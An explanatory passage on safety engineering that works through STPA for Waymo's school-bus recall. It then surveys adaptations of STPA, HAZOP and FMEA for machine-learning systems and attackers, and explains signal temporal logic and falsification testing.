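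The release managers are also part of a control loop, but theirs takes weeks. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a Field Safety Committee decides on urgent software fixes and a Safety Board decides on recalls. The committee approved the school-bus fix on 30 October 2025, and the first cars received it 44 days after the first known event.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard in a particular context. Analysts consider four possibilities for each command in the control structure: the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. Here are some results for the planner's command "proceed", which tells the car to start moving or keep moving.

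| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not give "proceed" when the car is blocking an ambulance and the road ahead is clear | Blocking a vehicle with priority |
| Given | The planner gives "proceed" when the car has stopped for a school bus with active signals | Passing a loading school bus |
| Wrong time | The planner gives "proceed" after the signals end but before the last child has left the road | Being too close to a person |
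| Wrong length of time | The planner keeps giving "proceed" after a school bus ahead turns on its red lights | Passing a loading school bus |
| Wrong length of time | The planner stops giving "proceed" when the car is halfway across a junction | Blocking a vehicle with priority |

The context is the most important part of these entries because a car that never moved would be useless, so engineers need to know exactly when moving is dangerous. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it. "The planner gives 'proceed' when it wrongly calculates that it is blocking the bus" would be a poor entry because it includes one cause of the command and could distract analysts from other causes.

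Analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and in the worst case the safeguard fails. Waymo pointed to its cars' ability to avoid people while passing a bus, but engineers would not want the planner to give the command even if that safeguard worked.

Each entry then becomes a constraint on the controller. For example, the planner must not give "proceed" while the car is stopped for a school bus with active signals. Writing down even an obvious constraint like this is useful because engineers can compare it with the others. The constraint from the first row is that the planner must give "proceed" when the car is blocking an ambulance. The two constraints conflict if an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, so engineers need to decide before the car is on the road what it should do in that situation.

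### Step four: loss scenarios

In the last step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller might break, its decision rules might be wrong, another controller might send it bad input, or its process model might be false. If the process model is false, analysts also have to explain why. Leveson and Thomas warn against just listing causes such as "sensor failure", because a list does not show how several causes combine.

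Take the case in which the planner gives "proceed" to a car that has stopped for a loading school bus. The recall suggests this scenario:

1. The car stops, and the bus's lights are flashing.
2. The predictor forecasts that the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, is trying to move.
3. The planner's process model now wrongly records the car as being in the way.
4. The rule for yielding to priority vehicles outranks the duty to wait.
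5. The planner gives "proceed", and the car passes the bus.

The scenario requires both a false process model and a wrong order of priority. Better predictions would make it rarer, but the car would still leave whenever it was actually in the way. Correcting the priority, as Waymo's remedy did, deals with both cases.

The remote assistant can also cause the same command. In January 2026 an assistant wrongly told a stopped Waymo car that a bus had no active signals. An analyst would ask what the assistant could see, how quickly they had to answer and what happened if the answer contradicted the car's own cameras. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied. Someone watching them might conclude there was no need to stop, though this is only one possibility to examine.

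The car may also be unable to see the signals. School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing* reports that in the Atlanta incident that led to NHTSA's investigation, the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street, stopped and then drove around it. Stop arms are on the driver's side, so the bus could hide them from a car on its right. A planner that treats "no stop arm detected" as "no stop arm out" would then have a false process model even though its detector made no mistake.

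Analysts must also consider how a hazard could occur when the planner gives the right command. For example, the planner might command a stop when the bus's red lights come on, but the car could slide past the bus on a wet road. Traditional methods also find this kind of problem.

The same reasoning applies higher up the control structure. Release managers create a hazard if they approve software that drives past a school bus while it is loading. Their process model may be wrong if they have seen a new predictor's accuracy scores but no test of how the planner uses its forecasts.

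### Turning the scenarios into requirements

Scenarios are useful only if they change the design. The ones above lead to requirements for several parts of the company.

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Planner | While the car is stopped for a school bus with active signals, no rule for yielding or making progress may trigger "proceed" |
| Predictor's interface | Report whether the bus's signals are active, inactive or unknown separately from any forecast of the bus's movement |
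| Planner | Treat unknown signals on a stopped school bus as active |
| Remote assistance | One person's answer may not release a car whose own sensors detect active signals |
| Tests | Tell the planner that it is blocking the bus while the signals are active, and check that the car stays still |
| Release process | After changing any component, repeat the tests of every planner rule that uses its output |
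| Release process | Compare the rate of passing stopped school buses before and after each release, and stop the release if it rises |

The test is the most important of these for a system with learned components. Before August 2025, engineers could have driven a simulated car past thousands of school buses without seeing the problem, because the old predictor did not produce the false judgement. Feeding the judgement directly to the planner shows what the car would do if a future predictor produced it.

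Each requirement has a drawback. A car that treats unknown signals as active may sit behind a parked school bus until someone helps it, and if that help comes from a remote assistant, the assistant's reliability matters again. STPA leaves such trade-offs to engineers, but it records the reason for each requirement. An engineer who wants to relax one later can trace it back to a scenario, an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss.

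The planner's requirement is also easier to state than to implement. If the planner follows written rules, an engineer can rank the duty to wait above the other rules, but an end-to-end model may have no separate rule to rank.

### What an analyst could have known in advance

An analyst in early August 2025 could have known most of what this example uses. The duty to stay stopped for school buses and the features meant to avoid impeding priority vehicles both existed before the faulty release. From these two facts alone, the analyst could have asked what the planner would do if it judged that it was blocking a school bus with active signals, and written the requirement and the test. The analyst could also have foreseen that remote assistants would sometimes give wrong answers.

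Only testing or experience, not STPA, could show that the new prediction method would produce the false judgement, and how often. But STPA could have made the false judgement harmless, because a planner with the right priorities stays still whatever the predictor forecasts.

This worked example does not show that a real team would have caught the flaw. It covers one command, one kind of vehicle and one pair of rules, all chosen with hindsight. A team analysing the whole car would have had to consider cyclists, trams, funeral processions and hundreds of other contexts, and might have spent its time on those instead.

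A team can narrow the search by checking pairs of rules. If a planner has 20 rules that can each call for moving or not moving, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, which the team could review in a few weeks. The search would be worthwhile because the problem extends beyond school buses. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, a wrong priority may also have sent its cars into motorway construction zones.

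Starting from the hazard also helps after an incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Philip Koopman judges that the December 2025 recall did not fully address the problem. A team that looks for every reason a stopped car might pass a loading school bus is more likely to identify the remote assistant as a possible cause before the next incident.

### The formal version

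Much of the analysis so far depends on someone thinking of the right context. To make this more systematic, Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gave unsafe control actions a mathematical form. Each one consists of four items, written (S, T, CA, C). S is the controller, T is whether it provides the command or not, CA is the command, and C is the context. For the school bus:

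- S = planner
- T = provided
- CA = "proceed"
- C = the car has stopped for a school bus, and the bus's signals are active

A context assigns each variable one value from a fixed set. Analysts take the variables from the hazards. Thomas's example is a controller that opens train doors. The train is moving or stopped, there is an emergency or not, and the train is aligned with a platform or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. Some variables do not matter in some cases, such as platform alignment when the train is moving, so Thomas fits all eight contexts into five rows of a table. Extra columns record whether the command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late.

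A small version for a robotaxi stopped near a school bus also has three variables with two values each: whether the bus's signals are active, whether the car is in the way of a priority vehicle, and whether a person is in the car's path. The eight resulting contexts fit into six rows.

| Bus's signals | In the way of a priority vehicle? | Person in the path? | Is "proceed" hazardous? | Does the yielding rule require "proceed"? |
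|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Active | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Inactive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inactive | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inactive | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inactive | No | No | No | No |

Both answers are "yes" in the first and third rows, which cover three of the eight contexts, so there the car cannot obey the yielding rule without creating a hazard. A designer would probably have dealt with the person in the path already, since avoiding people obviously comes before yielding. The first row is the conflict behind the Waymo recall.

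A computer can find these conflicts automatically. Thomas defines HP as true when providing a command causes a hazard, HNP as true when not providing it causes a hazard, and FP as true when the system needs the command to perform one of its functions. R is true when the specification requires the command. A good specification must then satisfy three conditions for every command and context:

- HP ⇒ ¬R (if giving the command is hazardous, do not require it)
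- HNP ⇒ R (if withholding it is hazardous, require it)
- FP ⇒ R (if a function needs it, require it)

If HP is true together with either HNP or FP, no specification can satisfy all three. The computer can flag the conflict, but people have to resolve it. Sometimes the best solution is to change the design. For instance, if a fire breaks out on Thomas's train while it is moving, passengers could die whether the doors open or stay shut. Thomas suggests giving passengers a way into the next carriage. Similarly, a robotaxi with an ambulance behind it and a school bus ahead might be able to pull over without passing the bus.

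The table also helps with learned components because it includes the context in which the car is blocking a priority vehicle, whether or not anyone expects that to happen near a loading school bus. Once designers decide that the car must wait in that context, they do not need to foresee that a new predictor will put the car there by mistake.

The number of contexts grows quickly, which makes the analysis difficult. If the bus's signals can also be unknown, the car can approach from ahead, behind or the side, the road can be two-lane, four-lane or divided, and a remote assistant can have answered "yes", "no" or not at all, then one command has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 contexts. Twenty variables with two values each would give more than a million.

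Thomas's procedure generates the list automatically and leaves engineers to remove the combinations that are not hazardous. They can often remove or confirm many at once. For example, a person in the car's path makes "proceed" hazardous whatever the other variables are, which settles half of the 324 contexts. The rest need more thought, partly because the law differs between types of road. The list is complete only for the chosen variables. If nobody includes the direction of approach, the procedure will never generate the case of a car that comes from a side street and cannot see the stop arm.

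### Objections and replies

STPA depends heavily on what its users know. Someone has to know that school buses are priority vehicles, that side streets can hide a stop arm and that remote assistants make mistakes. Thomas makes a similar complaint about fault trees, where analysts find causes from their own experience, with no systematic way to look for them and no rule for when to stop.

Leveson answers that STPA gives analysts an explicit model of the system and a fixed set of questions to ask about it. Training also matters. According to Thomas's tutorial, a proper course takes about 40 hours of practical instruction, and Leveson argues that the STPA teams in published comparisons with HAZOP are often inexperienced and do the analysis badly. This is plausible for a newer method, but critics could fairly reply that a method needs to work for the teams companies have. Missed hazards are also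 hard to count against STPA if a better analyst might always have found them.

The structured questions help most in the first three steps. In the fourth, analysts still have to imagine how things could go wrong, with no clear rule for when to stop. Thomas's own list of possible causes is marked "not intended to be complete".

Another objection is that analysts may draw the control structure wrongly. Leveson and Thomas reply that it need not be complete at the start, because the later steps reveal missing commands and feedback. They add that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. For example, remote assistance is officially information or advice, so an analyst might draw the remote assistant's "No" as information for the planner instead of a command. The analyst would then skip it in step three, but would still reach the same scenario in step four when considering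 what happens if the planner receives wrong information.

This reply works for arrows with the wrong label. It works less well if analysts leave out the remote assistants, because no step examines a message missing from the diagram. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that control structures do not usually capture physical layout, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. Layout matters a great deal on a road, and the diagram can show an arrow from the stop arm to the car's camera without showing that the bus is between them.

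Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is reasonable because a controller either gives a command or does not, and if it does, the command itself, its timing or its duration may be wrong. But this proves only that there is no fifth type, and an analyst who fills in all four columns can still miss a context that makes a control action unsafe.

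Thomas's tutorial similarly describes the complete set of unsafe control actions as fully bounding safe behaviour. That is true if the set is complete, but the method provides no way to show that it is. Leveson partly accepts that analysing a system before use is not enough, and proposes that companies identify the assumptions behind a safe design and watch for signs that they no longer hold.

Finally, STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this as a deliberate choice, arguing that early projects have no detailed design from which to calculate a probability, past data may not apply to a new system, and people are bad at estimating how often unusual events occur. They report finding real projects that had dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely even though they could plausibly happen. To set priorities, they suggest ranking the losses and tracing each result back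 to them.

Thomas has a more basic objection to assigning a probability that a requirement is flawed. A requirement is either flawed or not, so a 10 per cent probability only expresses ignorance. Engineers should fix the flaws they know about and look for the ones they don't.

This is convincing for the flaw itself, but a company can still measure how often the triggering situation occurs. When Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall, it looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year.

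Frequencies also matter when engineers resolve the conflicts they find with STPA. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus, whether the car should keep waiting depends on how long the bus is likely to stay, how much harm the delay could do and how likely a child is to step into the road. Engineers can use STPA to identify this decision, but they need estimates from other sources to make it well.

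## Hazard analysis adapted to learned components and to attackers

In the robotaxi example, the trouble began when a predictor wrongly forecast that a loading school bus was trying to move. An analyst using standard STPA can treat the forecast as bad input and design the planner to stay safe despite it. That may well prevent the accident, but the people who train the predictor still do not know why it misjudges the bus or what to change. Researchers have tried to answer those questions by extending STPA and adapting HAZOP and FMEA for machine learning. Others have extended STPA to cover attackers who deliberately cause dangerous commands.

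### Where the standard analysis stops

A learned predictor's errors come from choices its developers made about training examples, labels and the measure of error, long before the car encountered the bus. A diagram of the car on the road leaves out both the developers and their choices.

Analysts could add the teams that assemble data sets to the control diagram. Leveson's theory already covers managers and regulators, and such a team controls its data set much as a planner controls a car. In practice, analysts seldom did this. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and concluded that existing practice lacked control loops for the development process and a detailed model of the network's internals.

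### Extending the diagram back to the training data

The same paper introduces the DeepSTPA method to fill both gaps. In step two, analysts extend the control structure to cover the learned component's whole development, starting with its data. They also describe what each layer of the network does, so that in step four they can trace an unsafe command to a cause in the data or the network. The paper applies the method to automatic emergency braking. If the braking car missed a child in fog, analysts would ask who chose the training pictures and whether anyone checked them for children.

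The method requires a larger analysis than standard STPA. Its inventors compared the two themselves, on one system. The extra diagrams clearly helped them find more causes, but another team might not find the same ones, and nobody has measured whether fixing them makes a car safer.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a system that drives on motorways and hands control back to the driver when necessary. It divides the system's life into five stages: designing the training scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Analysts look for unsafe control actions at every stage, including actions by developers. Of the 14 examples given, 11 occur before deployment. In one, developers leave out tunnel entrances, where the light changes sharply. In another, they favour efficient cruising over safe merging, a conflict between requirements that is hidden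 in the training objective.

One of their examples is a predictor that misjudges when other cars will change lanes. Kou and colleagues give four possible causes:

- The training data contain too few complicated lane changes.
- The network is too simple to pick up the early signs.
- Delays between modules make the forecasts out of date.
- The training objective gives lane changes too little weight.

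Each cause leads to a requirement, such as more examples or a faster link between modules. An analysis of the car in operation does not give this kind of explanation. But the researchers did not train or test a predictor, so they could not tell which causes matter. Too little data, too simple a network and a badly weighted objective could explain almost any mistake by almost any learned component. To find the real cause, engineers would have to change one thing at a time, retrain and measure the result.

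Some of the entries also describe a bad result, such as "inaccurate prediction", instead of a command. An entry such as "the training team releases a predictor that it has not tested in dense traffic" would be more useful because it identifies who could prevent the problem.

In both methods, the half that looks inside the network is the more doubtful one. Kou and colleagues' version requires a model with separate modules for tasks such as perception and prediction, so it would not help with an end-to-end model without them. Individual layers rarely have a function that an engineer could specify, so it is hard to judge when one has performed badly.

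### AI systems whose role changes

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used standard STPA to analyse three systems, changing the method where the cases required it. The systems were a linear regression that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use to plan videos. They recorded the changes in a guideline called PHASE.

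In step one they widened the list of losses beyond death and injury to include the babies' privacy, the diabetic patient's comfort and autonomy, and the artist's creativity. They also drew the system's boundaries around activities such as data collection, because developers control those activities but not what a model learns from the data.

Step two of PHASE allows for roles that change. The sepsis model officially only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow it, the model in effect controls them. Waymo's remote assistants are similar, in that they officially only advise the cars.

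Step three needed the least change. The unsafe control actions included malfunctions, poor design choices and breakdowns in communication, such as model developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. In step four, a common cause was missing feedback between the people who built a data set and those who later trained a model on it. The researchers also added a kind of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do before anyone updates its safeguards.

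They describe this last kind as unique to AI, which seems too strong. Shell made the same kind of mistake at Moerdijk when it changed its catalyst without a new test. Developers who retrain a model every few weeks have many more chances to make it.

The lead author carried out all three analyses, but the amount of information available for each varied widely. The insulin analysis drew on eight months of monthly meetings with two researchers, while the sepsis analysis relied mainly on one meeting and a published article. The results are good evidence that STPA can handle different kinds of learning. No one has yet tested whether a company's own team would find the same hazards or change its product because of them.

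### Learned control policies

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy, a network that turns sensor readings directly into commands. Such a policy has no separate internal controllers to draw in step two, so in *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the policy's mission into phases. In step three they consider how its behaviour in each phase could be unsafe. In step four they look for loss scenarios by disturbing the sensors, the motors or the surroundings in experiments to see when the policy fails. Engineers then restrict where the policy may operate or change its training.

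The test case was a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest and stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After training the drone for 20 million steps, the researchers tested how well it flew around a tree in different winds.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

At 9 m/s the drone sometimes steered too weakly and sometimes too strongly, and the researchers concluded that its training had included too little disturbance of this kind. They also noticed that in still air the drone always got past the tree but came closer to it than 0.25 metres. This was a hazard without a loss, so it did not show up in the success rate.

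Senczyszyn and colleagues judged the drone safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. The evidence for this limit is weak because they appear to have made only 20 flights at each wind speed. A 95 per cent success rate therefore means one failure, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22 per cent. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would only rule out a failure rate above about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

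The method also needs many more flights as disturbances are added. The paper lists eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow motors and fog. Testing five levels of each in every combination, with 20 flights per combination, would take 7.8 million flights. The published results vary only the wind and the number of trees.

The researchers did not report whether the drone improved after the most important step, in which they added three million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. A new penalty is a new requirement, so it can be wrong like any other. Further training can also undo earlier gains, so engineers would need to repeat all the earlier tests on the retrained drone.

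### Guide words for data and robots

Some researchers have kept the older methods and changed what they apply them to. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the model. It gives some of the usual guide words new meanings and adds new ones. Here is how a few of them might apply to the pedestrian detector.

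| Guide word | Meaning for machine learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less | A smaller amount of data | Few pictures of children in fog |
| Wrong | A wrong setting or value | A label that marks a child as a traffic cone |
| Incapable | Data that nobody can label | A shape too blurred to identify |
| Perturbed | Data that an attacker has altered | Tampered pictures in the training set |

The researchers tried the method on the perception system of an underwater vehicle that finds its dock by itself. At the system level, "no action" led to an erratic path, because the current carries a vehicle that does nothing. One cause was missing camera data, and one remedy was a second, acoustic guidance system. At the development level, "wrong label" led to low accuracy, which the researchers call a latent hazard because it cannot hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on it.

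They link the levels partly by matching guide words, which they admit works only if experts choose the same words for the same problem. They also sketch a way to calculate how causes on different levels combine, but the probabilities they use are made up.

The method keeps HAZOP's assumption that danger comes from departures from the design intent, so it can miss flaws in the intent itself. Suppose the labelling instructions exclude people on scooters from the category "pedestrian". Labellers who follow the instructions make no error, so "wrong label" does not apply, and the car may still hit someone on a scooter. The guide word "less" has a similar weakness, because to apply it a team has to know how much data it intended to collect, and of what kinds. Writing this down first, as the National Academies suggest, would make the guide words much more useful.

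Analysts can also apply guide words to a robot's behaviour rather than its training. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for breast X-rays, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. They adapted SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software, whose guide words are "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". For instance, "early" covers a robot that responds before a necessary condition is met. They then used STPA to study unsafe actions by the people using the robot.

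Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, rather than from broken parts. Combining guide words with STPA suits these hazards because a guide word such as "early" draws attention to timing, while STPA covers what the patient and radiographer believe is happening. The robot is still a prototype, so the analysis has not yet been checked against experience with patients.

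### FMEA for the development process

Manufacturers have long used a form of FMEA in which each row covers a step in making the product rather than one of its parts. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to machine learning. The paper divides development into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and provides a template with likely failures, causes and remedies. For example, data may arrive so late that the season has changed, or developers may test a model on data too closely related to its training set. The second warning would have prompted a check for the problem Poh, Rösch and Stiller found in NAVSIM, whose test scenes were only metres from its training scenes.

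Teams still consider failures separately and multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A rare error near school buses might score 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, while frequent jerky braking scores 4 × 8 × 6 = 192 and ranks higher. Many teams therefore review every very severe failure, whatever its total score.

More fundamentally, the ML FMEA assumes that good development produces a safe component, but a team could complete all 11 steps well and still train a predictor for the wrong task. The original paper had no worked application and stated that a proof of concept was still needed. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards of the whole system, and a step for constructing the correct answers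 or rewards used in training. It also introduces scoring criteria for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous.

Step Zero moves FMEA closer to STPA. Its value will depend on how much of the system a team includes in the analysis. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image models, warns that the choice of scope can drastically change the results.

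### A misjudged bus in two analyses

The predictor that misjudges a stopped school bus can show how extending STPA to development differs from using the FMEA template. Suppose developers label each vehicle in their recordings with what it did over the next few seconds. The STPA column below follows the pattern of Kou and colleagues' lane-change example, and the FMEA column adapts entries from the 2025 template.

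| | STPA extended to development | FMEA of the development process |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Include loading school buses from every direction of approach, with their signals on, off and hidden | Request recordings from school terms as well as holidays, and check the labels |
| Training | Give errors about stopped buses enough weight | Watch for signs that the model is memorising its examples |
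| Tests | Measure errors on stopped school buses separately | Use several measures of error, and data independent of the training set |
| Interface | Put a time on each forecast, and make the planner discard old ones | Set a minimum score that the predictor must reach before release |

The template's warning about seasons would help here, since a fleet that recorded mostly in July would have few recordings of school buses loading. The problem with the labels is harder to notice. If a bus pulls away three seconds after the last child boards, the label "about to move" is correct even for a moment when its lights were flashing, so someone checking for wrong labels would accept it. An analyst who starts from the danger to children is more likely to ask whether the predictor should also learn that the bus is loading.

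The weight matters because these buses are rare. If they make up one in 10,000 training examples, a predictor that is wrong about every one of them loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Each would need about 100 times the weight of an ordinary example for them to make up 1 per cent of the total weight. Too much weight could make the car wait behind parked buses.

Testing them separately also takes some effort. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the predictor misjudges fewer than 1 per cent of loading buses, engineers would need about 300 different stops without an error. Repeated pictures of the same stop would not count as different stops. Engineers would also have to repeat the test after retraining.

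The two analyses differ most at the interface between the predictor and the planner. A forecast made just before the bus's red lights come on may be out of date when the planner uses it, and the STPA analysis leads directly to a requirement to address this. The template warns that integration can introduce failures, but its remedy is a performance threshold for the model. An improved predictor could pass that threshold and still disrupt the planner, as Waymo's new prediction method seems to have done.

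All these requirements only make the wrong forecast rarer, so a team with limited time should fix the planner's priorities first.

Teams often have limited time for hazard analysis. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who worked on or taught the engineering of complex systems. One had introduced a new hazard analysis method at a company, where people liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another complained that as soon as a review was finished, it had to start again. The sample is small, and some of the 37 people the researchers approached may have been reluctant to discuss known risks. But the complaint is serious for methods that add four stages of development to the analysis, because someone has to check the tables after each change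 to the system, even if a language model drafts them.

### Adding attackers

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presents STPA-Sec, a method that focuses on the system structure that allows an attack to cause a loss. Security teams often begin instead with possible attackers and the weaknesses they might exploit. In STPA-Sec, analysts use the same losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions as in a safety analysis. In step four, they also ask how someone could cause each unsafe control action on purpose.

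For the robotaxi beside a school bus, the dangerous command is still "proceed". The planner might give it because the predictor is wrong, a remote assistant makes a mistake, or an attacker interferes with the sensors or sends a false answer in the assistant's name. The car must not proceed on one person's answer while its own sensors detect active signals. This requirement protects against both the assistant's mistake and the attacker's false message. If the safety and security teams analyzed the hazard separately, each might assume that the other had dealt with it.

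A joint analysis can also expose conflicts. Safety engineers may want a command that stops every car in a city during an emergency, but an attacker who gained control of it could block the streets. If both uses appear in the same table, engineers can decide who may give the command and how the cars should check it. When the control structure includes development, analysts can also ask who could alter the training data and whether anyone would notice.

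STPA does not estimate probabilities, which is easier to defend for attacks than for accidents because failure rates are of little use in predicting deliberate attacks. But almost every command could be a target, and without probabilities STPA gives little help in deciding which to protect first.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) tested STPA-Sec in a war game about a group of surveillance drones supervised by one person. Defenders used it to anticipate attacks and choose protections. Attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version to plan attacks. They came up with 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated 10. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded.

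Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks, but no group of defenders used another method for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 10 out of 21 is a good result. The published counts also do not show whether the attacks that defenders anticipated were the ones that failed. Because both sides used versions of the same method, they may have overlooked the same things.

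The defenders also missed an entire hazard that the attackers listed, which was a drone becoming uncontrollable. This is surprising because listing hazards is one of the simpler parts of STPA and does not require detailed knowledge of the design. A drone can also become uncontrollable by accident, so a second team working separately could be worthwhile even where nobody expects an attack.

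## Writing requirements formally and searching for dangerous scenarios

The STPA of the robotaxi produced requirements in ordinary English. For example, no yielding rule may make a car drive away from a school bus that is loading. Testers have to interpret a sentence like this each time they use it. If engineers rewrite it as a formula, a computer can check every simulated drive against it, search for a drive that violates it, and look for conflicts with the car's other rules.

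### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating how measured quantities such as speed and distance are allowed to behave over time. Its basic statements are comparisons such as v ≤ 0.1. Formulas combine these comparisons using "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and time operators. G[0,60] means "at every moment in the next 60 seconds", and F[0,60] means "at some moment in the next 60 seconds".

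Take the rule that whenever a school bus's lights are flashing and the bus is within 20 metres, the car's speed stays at or below 0.1 metres per second. The limit is slightly above zero because speed sensors are imprecise. If v is the car's speed and d its distance from the bus, the formula for a minute of driving is:

G[0,60] ((flashing ∧ d ≤ 20) → v ≤ 0.1)

This version is too strict. A car doing 10 metres per second breaks it the instant a bus 15 metres ahead turns on its lights, because no car can stop at once. An engineer might allow three seconds by replacing the last part with F[0,3] (v ≤ 0.1), but that is too weak. A car could then creep past the bus as long as it paused at least once every three seconds. A better version requires the car to be at rest once the lights have flashed nearby for three seconds:

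G[0,60] (G[0,3] (flashing ∧ d ≤ 20) → F[3,3] (v ≤ 0.1))

Researchers have translated many traffic laws this way. *ROMAN* (2026) tests the driving software Apollo against 81 STL formulas that describe violations of Chinese traffic law. The formulas cover only common and important violations that the researchers could express in STL. A duty to drive "with due care", for example, has no obvious formula.

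### How close a run came to breaking the rule

A drive either satisfies a formula or breaks it, but a computer searching for violations also needs to know when it is getting close. Robustness is a number that measures this. It is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard way to calculate it:

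- For a comparison such as v ≤ 0.1, take the margin, 0.1 − v.
- For "not A", reverse the sign of A's robustness.
- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two values.
- For "if A then B", take the larger of B's value and the value of "not A", since the rule holds if A is false or B is true.
- For G, take the smallest value over the period, and for F the largest.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from a bus whose lights are flashing, and a simulator records the car's speed as 0, 0 and 1.5 metres per second. The first version of the rule is enough here because the car has already stopped. The margins for speed are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4. The bus is inside the 20-metre limit by 10 metres, so "not A" has a value of −10, which is lower than all three margins and so does not affect the result. The robustness of the run is the smallest margin, −1.4, and because it is negative, the car has broken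 the rule.

If the bus had been 19 metres away, "not A" would have been −1 and so would the robustness, even though the car was moving just as fast. The calculation compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends partly on the choice of units. Engineers often rescale the quantities first, or use a search method that allows for the difference in units.

### Searching for a violation

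Falsification is a search for a run with negative robustness. Engineers first decide what can vary, such as where the bus is when its lights come on, how fast the car is going and what the traffic behind it does. An optimiser picks values for these, a simulator runs the scenario, and a monitor calculates the robustness. The optimiser uses the result to choose the next scenario, and the process repeats until the robustness falls below zero or the search reaches its time or simulation limit. The method needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works on a neural network as well as on written rules.

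Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The optimiser sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three. Full throttle at only the first three points gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2, which violates the rule. In the first run the car exceeds 120 just after the 20 seconds end, which the rule allows. If the engineers had meant to limit speed for the whole drive, the search would not have revealed their mistake.

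The school-bus rule is harder to falsify because a stationary car has a robustness of exactly 0.1 whether or not its planner is close to moving off, so the optimiser gets no signal that it is approaching a violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found a similar problem with rules about gears, which change in whole steps. Their method never found violations of two of the four gear rules, although the best rival tool found violations of both every time. For the bus, engineers could also track something that changes gradually, such as the predictor's estimate of how likely the car is to be blocking a priority vehicle, and have the optimiser try to increase it.

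### What searches have found

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools on shared test systems. Some of these systems use neural networks as controllers, including one that levitates a magnet and one that runs a steam condenser. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the 2025 results with their own method, which uses the language model gpt-5-mini as the optimiser and stops after 100 simulations. The table gives the average number of simulations needed to find a violation.

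| Requirement | Random inputs | Best competition tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, NN | 39 | 2 | 97, in one run of ten |
| Magnet, NNβ | None found | 31 | None found |
| Magnet, NNx | None found | 192 | 1 |
| Steam condenser | None found | 45 | None found |

The best tool, FReaK, learns a simplified model of the system and calculates which inputs should break a requirement. It found a violation in every run, including for three requirements where 15,000 random simulations found none. A tester who saw only the random simulations would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the controller breaks each of these requirements for fewer than one random input in 5,000. That conclusion could be correct but falsely reassuring, because the inputs a system receives in use are not random.

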